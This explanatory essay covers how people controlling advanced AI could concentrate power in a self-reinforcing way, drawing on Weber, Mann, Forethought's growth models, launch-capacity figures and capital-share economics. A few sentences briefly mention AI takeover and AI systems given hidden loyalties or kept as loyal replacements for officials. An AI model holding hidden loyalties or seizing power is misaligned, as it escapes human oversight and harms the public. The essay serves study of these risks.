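# How AI Controlled by a Few People Could Concentrate Power in a Self-Reinforcing Way

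## What it means for power to reinforce itself through AI

AI-enabled concentration of power happens when the people who control advanced AI systems gain a growing share of the power in a society, or in the world. They might be the executives of a company that builds AI models, the owners of the computers that run them, or the officials of a government that controls both. The worry is that an early advantage can lead to a larger one. For example, money from AI can buy political influence, which can secure favourable laws or military contracts that bring in more money. This can happen without the AI misbehaving, unlike an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for goals of their own. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which humans in general slowly lose influence, because some humans gain power.

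Critics of corporate power took up the subject early. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, described AI as a matter of concentrated corporate power in a 2023 report and again in *Artificial Power* (2025). It based its case on what had already happened. Google, Meta and Microsoft had gathered enough data, computing infrastructure and money to push out competitors or buy them, and AI's leaders were lobbying for more electricity for data centres. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle advanced AI, instead considered what would happen if AI came to do most human work. So did *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The two sides disagree about the technology. AI Now says its argument holds whether or not AI works well, and adds that it often doesn't. 80,000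 Hours is considering AI that could run much of an economy, and is concerned not just about a few firms becoming too powerful but about a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future.

### Power and its four sources

Definitions of power in this literature tend to go back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He distinguished power from authority, which exists only where one party gives commands that a particular group is likely to obey. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if it can issue orders and expect the others to follow them regardless of content. Similarly, an AI company that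 half an economy depends on can dictate terms without ever giving an order.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition of power for AI. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. On this definition, power becomes more concentrated when one person or a small group gains a larger share of that ability.

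A person's share of power can shrink even as people become more capable together. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. Collective power rose enormously in the twentieth century, when world population roughly quadrupled and the average lifespan doubled. AI could bring another such rise while fewer people hold distributive power. Citizens might end up richer and healthier but with less say than before, so rising living standards would be poor evidence that power had stayed spread out.

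Mann traces power to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff's essay on Mann's theory, compares power to energy in the natural sciences because power has no single basic form and people can turn any form of it into any other.

| Source | What it rests on | An example of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shared meaning, norms and ritual | The Catholic Church offered answers about death and guilt, and believers gave it money (ideological into economic) |
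| Economic | Extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming the produce of nature | Late-medieval merchants lent states the money to raise larger armies (economic into military) |
| Military | Organised physical violence | Commanders overthrow the political leaders they officially serve (military into political) |
| Political | Regulating a territory and settling its disputes | Medieval kings drew part of their income from judicial fees (political into economic) |

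Mann's separation of military from political power is useful for understanding AI because a company could write the software that runs a country's weapons without holding any public office. But Schroeder calls the separation contentious in the introduction to *An Anatomy of Power*, and most theorists treat armies as part of the state. Domhoff defends it by pointing to military coups, which could not happen if armies and governments were a single thing.

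Converting one kind of power into another is also harder than it looks in the table. Mann argues that the four sources of power are partly autonomous from one another, which is why many rich people fail to get what they want from governments. He also gives science very little distributive power of its own. Physicists made nuclear power possible, but economic, political and military power holders put it to use. If AI follows that pattern, it will empower people other than those who build it. But many of today's builders are companies with revenue and owners, so they already hold one of the four sources, economic power.

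### Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs call a scenario "extreme" only if AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the resulting order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Each of the three parts of this definition has its own mechanisms.

An actor first has to acquire the power. Access to the best AI can become unequal slowly, as one lab or country builds on a lead, or quickly, if AI research becomes automated in one place. It can also become unequal suddenly, when somebody hacks AI systems, gives them hidden loyalties or takes control of them by law or force. Chips and data centres are another route, because a few companies and countries control most of them. People overlook the possibility of unequal *benefit* from equal access. A government with a large security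 service gets more out of a surveillance model than a citizen who has the same model on a laptop. A developer could sell its AI to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic gain. Making AI widely available therefore does not by itself prevent power from concentrating.

Power that sits unused has not yet disempowered anyone, and so Stead and Hobbs make disempowerment of the majority a separate condition. Their four forms of it map closely onto Mann's sources:

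- political: coups, democratic backsliding, and companies capturing the bodies that govern them
- economic: the loss of income from work, and dependence on whoever owns the indispensable infrastructure
- coercive: automated surveillance and enforcement, or a decisive military lead
- epistemic, meaning control over what people can know: censorship, manipulation, and AI systems that select what they see

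The next stage is entrenchment, when nobody can any longer contest or reverse concentrated power. In the past, something usually weakened a ruler's power. Generals and senior officials could withdraw their support, workers and soldiers could withhold their labour, and foreign rivals could catch up. If none of these happened, the ruler's death still ended their rule. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all of these limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials and workers, a growing lead in AI could keep rivals behind, and the ruler's values could persist in the systems after the ruler's death. A society might also come to depend on those systems so heavily that it could not switch them off.

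These parts can occur separately. For example, a company may acquire a great deal of power while most people keep their say in how they live, and a dictator may disempower an entire country but be gone in ten years. Present conditions are well short of the extreme case. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1 percent of world GDP, and that a successful power grab over a single government, however strong, would still leave many important decisions with others. Stead and Hobbs use "self-reinforcing" to describe the order that exists at the end, which could come about through a loop in which each gain in power makes the next easier, or through one successful act of force.

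### What goes back in

Discussions of AI risk often confuse the loop of power with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. If this process ran very fast, it would result in an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement and the loop of power are both feedback loops, and the same company might be at the centre of both, but they differ in what gets reinvested. Recursive self-improvement puts AI output into building better AI. In a loop of power, an actor uses its gains to acquire more chips, wealth, influence or force, which can happen even if the AI itself doesn't improve.

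A self-reinforcing loop could run even on AI that isn't improving, mostly through the AI workforce, meaning many copies of AI systems doing work that would otherwise need human staff. Large undertakings have always needed large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million by 80,000 Hours' count. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that this slows anyone trying to turn money into labour. A billionaire has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, and organisations reach a size beyond which extra staff add little. Copies of an AI system need only computing power. Wealth therefore turns much faster into the capacity to get things done, and Hadshar expects this to strengthen the feedback between wealth and power, though she says a shortage of computing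 power would slow it.

Recursive self-improvement can strengthen this loop. A developer whose AI pulled far ahead would have a better workforce than anyone else for sales, lobbying or weapons. Revenue can also support self-improvement by paying for the computers that run AI research. But power can reinforce itself without recursive self-improvement. Suppose five companies have equally good models, none of which contributes to its successor, and employers use all five to replace staff. Income that used to go to wages now goes to the owners of the models, the chips and the businesses that use them, and the former staff can no longer threaten to stop working. Power has moved from many people to fewer, although no company has gained an advantage over the other four. Whether power keeps moving to fewer people depends on what the owners do with the income.

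Hadshar said that if AI had stopped advancing at its late 2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history. Extreme concentration seems to need much more capable AI, but human researchers could develop it by ordinary means, without AI having produced itself.

### When an advantage feeds itself

Nearly everyone with power uses it to get more, and most of them do not end up ruling anything. A process is self-reinforcing only if each round returns more advantage than rivals, laws and imitation take away. A little arithmetic makes the condition plain. Call an actor's lead over its rivals *A*. In each round reinvestment adds a fraction *g* to the lead, and competitors, regulators and copycats remove a fraction *d*. The lead after one round is

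*A* × (1 + *g* − *d*)

and it grows only while *g* is larger than *d*. Start with a lead of 10, a gain of 30 percent and a loss of 20 percent. After ten rounds the lead is about 26. Now raise the loss to 40 percent and change nothing else. The same actor, reinvesting just as hard, has a lead of about 3.5.

In practice, neither rate would stay constant. For example, *d* rises when a company becomes conspicuous and attracts lawsuits, and falls when the company captures its regulator. *A* also has to measure a lead over others, because a firm that doubles its revenue while its rivals triple theirs has lost ground.

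*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes one company whose market power faded and another that used its power to keep its monopoly. The video-rental chain Blockbuster built a network of local stores that competitors could not easily match, but it lost this advantage when people began renting films over the internet. The East India Company began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the Treasury renewed the monopoly in return. More lobbying and bribes helped the company keep its monopoly until 1813 for most goods and until 1833 for tea.

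Zingales calls this pattern, in which money buys political power and political power makes money, the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Market power strengthens it. A dominant firm is better at winning political favours, partly because officials expect it to be around to hire them later, and it has more to fear from politicians who might take its profits.

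Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its revenue of about $80 billion, by Zingales's figures. Zingales takes this small share to mean that big companies seldom need to pay for what they want. That is possible, but the argument is awkward because heavy spending would also have counted as evidence of influence. Outcomes are a better guide to influence than spending. Zingales cites a finding by Lambert (2015) that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, though those banks may differ from other banks in other ways.

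Suppose an AI developer sells AI services to businesses and spends the revenue on chips and data centres, which let it run more copies of its model. Most copies serve customers, but some do the company's own legal and policy work. Government departments begin to use the service too, and officials come to rely on its analysis. When legislators start drafting licensing rules for AI, the company can send them detailed text overnight, along with a plausible warning that strict rules would hand the lead to a foreign country. The resulting law requires safety tests that cost the company little but a newcomer a great deal. Some newcomers give up. The company raises its prices and begins the cycle again with more revenue than it had before.

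The company can lose some of its advantage at every step. A rival with a similar model may undercut it before it earns the revenue, or the chip supplier, knowing how badly the company needs chips, may charge enough to take most of the profit. Other AI companies may lobby for the opposite rule. A journalist may obtain the draft with the company's edits in it, leading the legislators to back away.

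80,000 Hours tells a story in which a fictional company, Apex AI, uses its power to gain more. Apex wins three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the country's computing power for AI, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. The story shows how the steps might connect, but not how likely they are. It also begins with an intelligence explosion, which gives Apex a lead that the developer in the previous example never had.

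The best reason to expect the leaks to stay open is that almost everybody would lose if they closed, including most of the people who are powerful now. Hadshar accepts this as the main objection to her view. She replies that people may not notice in time, may be dealing with a war or mass unemployment, or may be getting rich enough from their investments not to mind. She also doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speed will work at the speed of AI. Zingales's history gives some support to this last point. The United States took about four decades to rein in the corporate political power of the Gilded Age through campaign-finance law, antitrust suits and the break-up of banks and holding companies.

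## Growth models: when an economic lead widens and when it closes

A lead grows when reinvestment adds more to it than rivals take away, but the arithmetic so far used assumed numbers for both. Models of economic growth relate them to quantities that are measurable, at least in principle, such as the size of an economy and how fast others copy it.

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and both grow 2 percent a year. After 40 years they produce 4.42 and 2.21. The larger country has added twice as much output as the smaller one, so it is still twice as large.

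Under superexponential growth the percentage itself rises over time, and a lead can widen even though both countries follow the same rule. Tom Davidson gives a simple case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, and *t* is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.01, a country whose output starts at 2 initially grows 2 percent a year, and one whose output starts at 1 grows 1 percent. Forty years later, the first is growing 10 percent a year and the second less than 2 percent.

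| Years | Both grow 2 percent a year | Ratio | Growth rises with size (*k* = 0.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.97 and 1.49 | 2 | 3.33 and 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 4.42 and 2.21 | 2 | 10 and 1.67 | 6 |

The smaller country takes 50 years to reach an output of 2, the larger country's starting level. Under the equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite in that same year. No real economy can do that, so the equation can only describe the period before energy, materials or something else runs short.

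Davidson expects AI to produce this kind of growth because an economy could spend its output on more AI workers, which would then produce more output. Today, extra machines soon add little output without more people to run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this argument includes robots that can do physical work, would remove that limit.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) roughly estimates how fast a robot workforce could grow. In its example, a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year. The robot can work around five times as many hours as a person, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After perhaps $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in under six months. An owner who spent all the proceeds on more robots could double their number about twice a year. The estimate is based on today's wages,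 but adding many robots would push down the price of the work they do.

Starting size also matters less if *k* differs between countries. A country that starts with an output of 1 and a *k* of 0.03 overtakes one that starts with an output of 2 and a *k* of 0.01, and after 30 years their outputs are 10 and 5. One reason to expect such differences, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that authoritarian governments may be able to reinvest more of their countries' output or be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

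### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The obvious way to get one is by military force. Davidson asks whether a country could instead get one through economic growth, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions speculative.

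Trade is the first complication, because countries that trade freely with one another grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would be the smaller of two economies and would fall behind. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The US and its allies together already produce more than half, and Davidson thinks AI could take the US past that point on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the US at about 70 percent. Since a 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, the increase has to apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which is now one to three. Multiplying that ratio by eight gives the US a share of 73 percent.

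A bloc that produces just over half of world output is still far from dominance. If a bloc starts with 60 percent and both sides follow Davidson's equation with no trade or copying between them, its share reaches 80 percent once its output has grown sixfold. Its share reaches 99 percent only after its output has grown 196-fold, by which time output in the rest of the world has roughly tripled. The bloc's growth would have to keep speeding up through more than seven doublings of output without hitting a limit. Davidson accepts that output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and finds it plausible that with the most advanced technology it could double in weeks.

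No country makes everything its growth depends on, either. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson replies that this setback might be temporary. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. The reply depends on how evenly the damage is spread. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only one-third, its share would fall to 43 percent and the others would pull ahead.

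People might also refuse to join a winning bloc for fear that it would later split and leave them behind. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson suggests that people might take this risk anyway, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

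### How copying limits a lead

Technological diffusion is the objection Davidson finds hardest to answer. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the US for much of the late twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, or buy a robot and take it apart.

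American companies would have strong reasons to help this along. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the US, and AI that can design better machines is worth most to people who can build them. Davidson imagines American AI directing German workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. The US would end up poorer than it could have been in exchange for a larger share of the world economy, and its AI companies might lose the business to Chinese ones.

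Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He isn't sure any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is the US and its allies doing so against authoritarian countries, by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized a government in a coup might also try, using obedient AI systems to run the state and stop any trade that helped others catch up.

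If AI did the research, the leading country might not need to do as much to block copying. People leak secrets, change employers and talk to spies, but an automated laboratory might have no people in it who knew anything worth stealing. Faster research could also leave copiers further behind. If research in the leading country ran a hundred times faster than it does now, and engineers elsewhere still needed six months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, the leader would make fifty years of progress at today's pace in that time.

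This reply works best if the followers have no comparable AI. If they can build or rent it, their copying speeds up too, and copying a finished product should still be easier than inventing one. Spying may also account for only a small part of diffusion, compared with companies selling products and publishing results. Much then depends on how many months the leader's AI is ahead of the AI everyone else can use.

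A small model makes it easier to see how copying holds a lead in check. The numbers are only an illustration. Let the leader grow 4 percent a year, and let the follower's growth depend on how far behind it is:

follower's growth = 2% + 2% × ln(gap)

The gap is the leader's output divided by the follower's, and ln is the natural logarithm. When the leader is twice as large, the follower grows 3.4 percent a year, which is slower than the leader's 4 percent, so the gap widens. If the leader is five times as large, the follower has more to copy and grows 5.2 percent, so the gap narrows. The gap settles at about 2.7, where ln(gap) equals 1 and both grow 4 percent, and the leader keeps that proportional lead indefinitely.

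The limit is very sensitive to the growth and copying rates. If the leader halves the effect of copying, from 2 percent to 1 percent, the gap settles at 7.4. If copying stays at 2 percent but the leader grows 10 percent a year, the gap settles at 55. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising, as in Davidson's equation, the gap never settles unless copying also speeds up.

### Space as a way to keep a lead

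A lead that copying would eventually close could become permanent if the leader used it to take something that followers could not get back. Davidson imagines a country that has 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. In time, technology approaches its limits and other countries catch up. But if the leader has meanwhile claimed 90 percent of the solar system, it still has more resources than they do. Less than one billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would have far more than anyone could produce here.

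In that example space preserves the lead without increasing it. A country with 60 percent of world output would end up with nearly everything only if arriving first in space brought gains out of proportion to its size. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might, partly because latecomers would have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity, while an industry already in space would not. Someone other than the leader on Earth could also gain the advantage. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor guesses that growth on Earth alone would decide the outcome before anyone needed space. Another replies that a weaker power could overtake the leader by being first to build a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

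No one is close to doing that, but access to orbit is already very concentrated. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, carried about 75 percent of everything people sent into space in 2025, according to Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) puts the figure at 81 percent, with 2,330 tonnes against 537 tonnes for everyone else.

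The share could rise further with Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket. In an interview released in November 2026 through Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, Davidson and the physicist Avi Parrack discussed why Starship could give the US around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. If the rest of the world kept launching 537 tonnes a year, the US would have to launch about 53,000 tonnes a year to have 99 percent of the mass, or 23 times what SpaceX carried in 2025. Starship reached orbit for the first time only in September 2026. International Business Times' *SpaceX Starship Reaches Orbit for the First Time* (2026) reported that it released 26 satellites, but an engine failed and SpaceX cut the flight short. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* gives China about a 20 percent chance of passing the US in yearly launches by 2030, though a country could launch more often and still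 carry much less.

Parrack and Davidson also considered whether the US could use such a lead to keep its rivals out of space. Rivals could jam or hack satellites, fire lasers at them from the ground, or attack launch sites. Parrack expects the US to build the capability to exclude rivals but not use it. Exclusion goes well beyond peaceful growth, because a country can't shut others out of orbit just by having a larger economy.

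The American lead in launches is also largely one company's lead. SpaceX accounts for 94 percent of launches from the US, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), and it also runs a frontier AI developer, xAI, which it acquired. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* raises the possibility that orbit becomes a cheap place to run AI, in which case SpaceX would probably control access to it. Forethought's interview with Parrack, *will we put data centers in space*, estimates that this would require launch costs of around $100 a kilogram or less. One reader put the chance of costs falling that far by 2032 at less than 5 percent.

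### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get a temporary lead by automating AI research first, then protect that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging its rivals. With a monopoly, the company would have nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking but very few factories. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital (its buildings, machines and equipment) at about $400 trillion, so even a company spending $1 trillion a year could not buy half of it.

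Instead, the company would have to build machines that build more machines. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to multiply it before a rival catches up in AI. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Elsewhere, Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have around $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson originally said he would bet against capital doubling monthly so soon. He later added that he found the scenario more plausible because the company might by then have AI well beyond AGI.

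A company can withhold sales that would help its competitors more easily than a country can, because its managers can refuse to sell, whereas a government has to restrain many firms that want to. But a company is also subject to a government, which has strong reason to intervene if a private firm starts to acquire the industrial base of a military power. Davidson calls the scenario plausible but unlikely.

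### From revenue to computing power

A company would need a way to pay for its chips long before it owned half the world's machinery. It can spend the revenue from selling AI on more computing power, which makes the AI more capable and so easier to sell. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when such a loop can keep accelerating without outside help.

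They describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose that 1 percent more computing power for training raises an AI's capability by *a* percent, and that 1 percent more capability raises revenue by *b* percent. If the company spends a constant share of its revenue on new computing power, the growth of that computing power speeds up only when

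*a* × *b* > 1

For example, suppose *a* is 0.5. If *b* is 1.5, the product is 0.75. The company's computing power keeps growing, but its growth rate falls by about 16 percent each time the stock doubles. If *b* is 2.5, the product is 1.25, and the growth rate rises by about 19 percent with each doubling.

This loop can run without recursive self-improvement, as long as customers pay enough for each improvement. Other loops can help. Revenue also pays for data and the computers that run experiments, and AI systems may help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up, so several together may sustain an acceleration even if each would fade alone. With strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

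They haven't yet estimated the strength of the loop through revenue. Their one calibration covers only the loop through AI research, which it puts below the threshold. To reach the threshold, a one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. A rough calculation from engineers' own reports gives about 9 percent, though the effect seems to be growing. The revenue loop is harder to measure because AI companies still pay for much of their computing power with investors' money. Investors can keep the loop going when *a* × *b* is less than 1, but only as long as they expect the revenue to arrive.

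A company whose growth sustains itself may still not gain on its rivals. Competitors with similar models can sustain their growth in the same way, and they bid for the same chips. One company can double its purchases without much effect on the price, but if every developer tries this, the price rises and each dollar of revenue buys less computing power. But if growth accelerates and rivals cannot copy what the leader learns, the largest company's lead widens, as the larger country's did in Davidson's equation. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could then lead to large differences in power.

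### What the models leave out

All of these models treat an economy or a company as a single actor with a single quantity of output. Real output consists of chips, roads, food and much else, and Davidson acknowledges that a country needs many of these at once to keep growing. A country's total output also doesn't show who receives the income. If the US produced 90 percent of the world's output, the equation would be the same whether the gains were spread among its citizens or went almost entirely to the owners of one firm.

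Davidson sets aside war and the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. But the countries with the most to lose would anticipate that lead, and some have nuclear weapons. Domestic opposition can also slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

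In Davidson's equation, a lead widens mainly because growth accelerates, but he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason for doubt is that when some work becomes very cheap, the work that remains expensive makes up more of the economy and limits how fast it can grow. Farming, for example, became much more productive over the past century and now accounts for less than 1 percent of US output.

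Businesses don't expect explosive growth soon either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. They were considering AI that firms can buy and use in the near future, so the survey is weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all human work. But if growth stays close to exponential, a country or company won't pull away from its rivals merely because it is larger. It would need some other reason to keep growing faster.

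## Models of ownership and competition: who captures the gains

A country could outgrow the rest of the world while most of its citizens gained very little. National income goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital, which means machines, buildings, software and everything else productive besides labour. In rich countries, the owners' share has historically ranged between 20 and 40 percent, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). AI could push it far above 40 percent if machines can easily replace people.

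### When machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise 10 percent relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, so σ is 2.

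The same number determines how the split of income changes as owners accumulate machines. They have more machines earning a return, but each one earns less because machines have become plentiful. If σ is constant and technology doesn't otherwise change, the two effects combine like this, where *c* is a constant:

capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (capital ÷ labour)^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose owners start with a third of national income and the number of workers stays the same.

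| σ | Owners' share after capital doubles | After capital grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 83% |

When σ is below 1, owners' share of income shrinks as they accumulate more capital. If σ is low enough, such as 0.5, their total income falls too. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where every well-owner digs more wells, until water is so cheap that the owners earn less than before. They think accumulation held down the owners' share in the past because machines needed people to run them. A review they cite of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that accumulation by the rich has long driven up their share of income. But they expect the claim to come true once AI and robots can do all the work, because extra machines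 would then stay useful without people to run them.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do any valuable work. AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality and live performance (Fortune, 2026). A worker's wage approaches the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages could still be higher than today's. For example, if output grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages grow from 60 to 120, workers earn twice as much, but their share falls from 60 percent to 1.2 percent.

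This shift concentrates income because capital is spread much more unequally than the ability to work. One person can own a million machines but can supply only one person's labour. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

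Suppose the richest tenth of a population own 70 percent of the capital and earn 30 percent of the wages. When capital receives a third of national income, they get 43 percent of all income. When capital receives 80 percent, they get 62 percent, even though they own no more of the capital than before.

### When automation raises wages

Economists have worried about this for two centuries. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recounts how David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but had changed his mind by 1821. Machines have since taken over most of the work people did in Ricardo's day, yet wages have risen enormously.

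The usual explanation is that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose an architect needs 100 hours to design a house, and AI can do 90 hours of that work. If the lower price brings in 20 times as many customers, firms need twice as many architects and have to pay more to hire them. If it brings in only five times as many, half the architects lose their jobs. But people also get richer as goods become cheaper, and they spend the difference on things that nobody used to sell. Ben Thompson, replying to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, points out that farming once employed most people, and that their descendants found other valuable work.

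New tasks protect wages only as long as people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't do the jobs there. An AI system that could learn any job might do new tasks as soon as they appeared. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds that the labour share falls towards zero in every standard model of automation if automation goes far enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far automation will go, and whether customers will keep paying for a human when a machine is just as good.

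Albrecht accepts that owners' share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. It might stop at 60 or 80 percent, because investors stop building machines when the return no longer covers their costs. Fast progress raises those costs by making last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, capital has to earn 33 percent a year, however much of it already exists.

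That is a high bar over the long run, but early returns could easily exceed it. The robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate would earn more than twice its price in a year, though that assumes today's wages. Obsolescence also has a benefit for investors, because the progress that devalues their old chips lets them buy better ones for the same money. Albrecht's argument makes a labour share of exactly zero look unlikely, but it gives less reason to rule out a fall from 60 percent to 20 percent.

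### How ownership compounds

Even if the capital share stopped rising, ownership could still become more concentrated, because some owners earn higher returns than others. Take a group that owns 30 percent of all capital and earns 7 percent a year, while everyone else earns 4 percent. Both save everything they earn. After 30 years, starting from a total of 100, they have

30 × 1.07³⁰ = 228 and 70 × 1.04³⁰ = 227

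so the group now owns half. It owns 70 percent after 60 years and 88 percent after 100. Nobody in the example has become poorer, and everyone else's capital has more than tripled in the first 30 years.

The result is sensitive to what people do with their returns and what the government takes.

| Change to the example | Group's share after 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The government takes 30 percent of everyone's returns | 44% |
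| The group pays a yearly tax of 1 percent of its starting capital value for that year | 43% |
| Everyone spends half their returns | 40% |
| An inheritance tax moves 40 percent of the group's capital to everyone else in year 30 | 30% |
| Everyone else adds savings from wages worth 3 percent of their capital each year | 30% |

People without capital usually acquire it through wages, so the last row connects compounding to automation. If the labour share collapses, most people lose their means of catching up, and small differences in returns or thrift last much longer. Trammell and Patel make the same point about countries. Poor countries have grown quickly by bringing in machines for their underemployed workers to use, and they could no longer grow this way if machines ran without workers.

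The gap between 7 and 4 percent also has to persist for decades. It could, because large investors can hire better managers and buy into private companies that are closed to the public. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, by Trammell and Patel's figures. Anthropic, a frontier developer, filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026, but the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) had already reported a valuation of $965 billion. Small investors who buy in at that stage have missed most of the growth. But AI could also narrow the gap by making good investment advice cheap and helping small savers pool their money. High returns usually come with high risk, so the people in the top group may change even if the group as a whole does well.

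Inheritance has historically broken up fortunes because owners divided them among several children, some of whom spent the money. Dividing a fortune leaves the family's combined share of wealth unchanged but gives each member less to control. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the principal. In an economy without wages, an heir who spent a fortune would have no way to earn it back.

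Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated among countries because capital can move between them. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a return of 100 percent, it takes less than a year.

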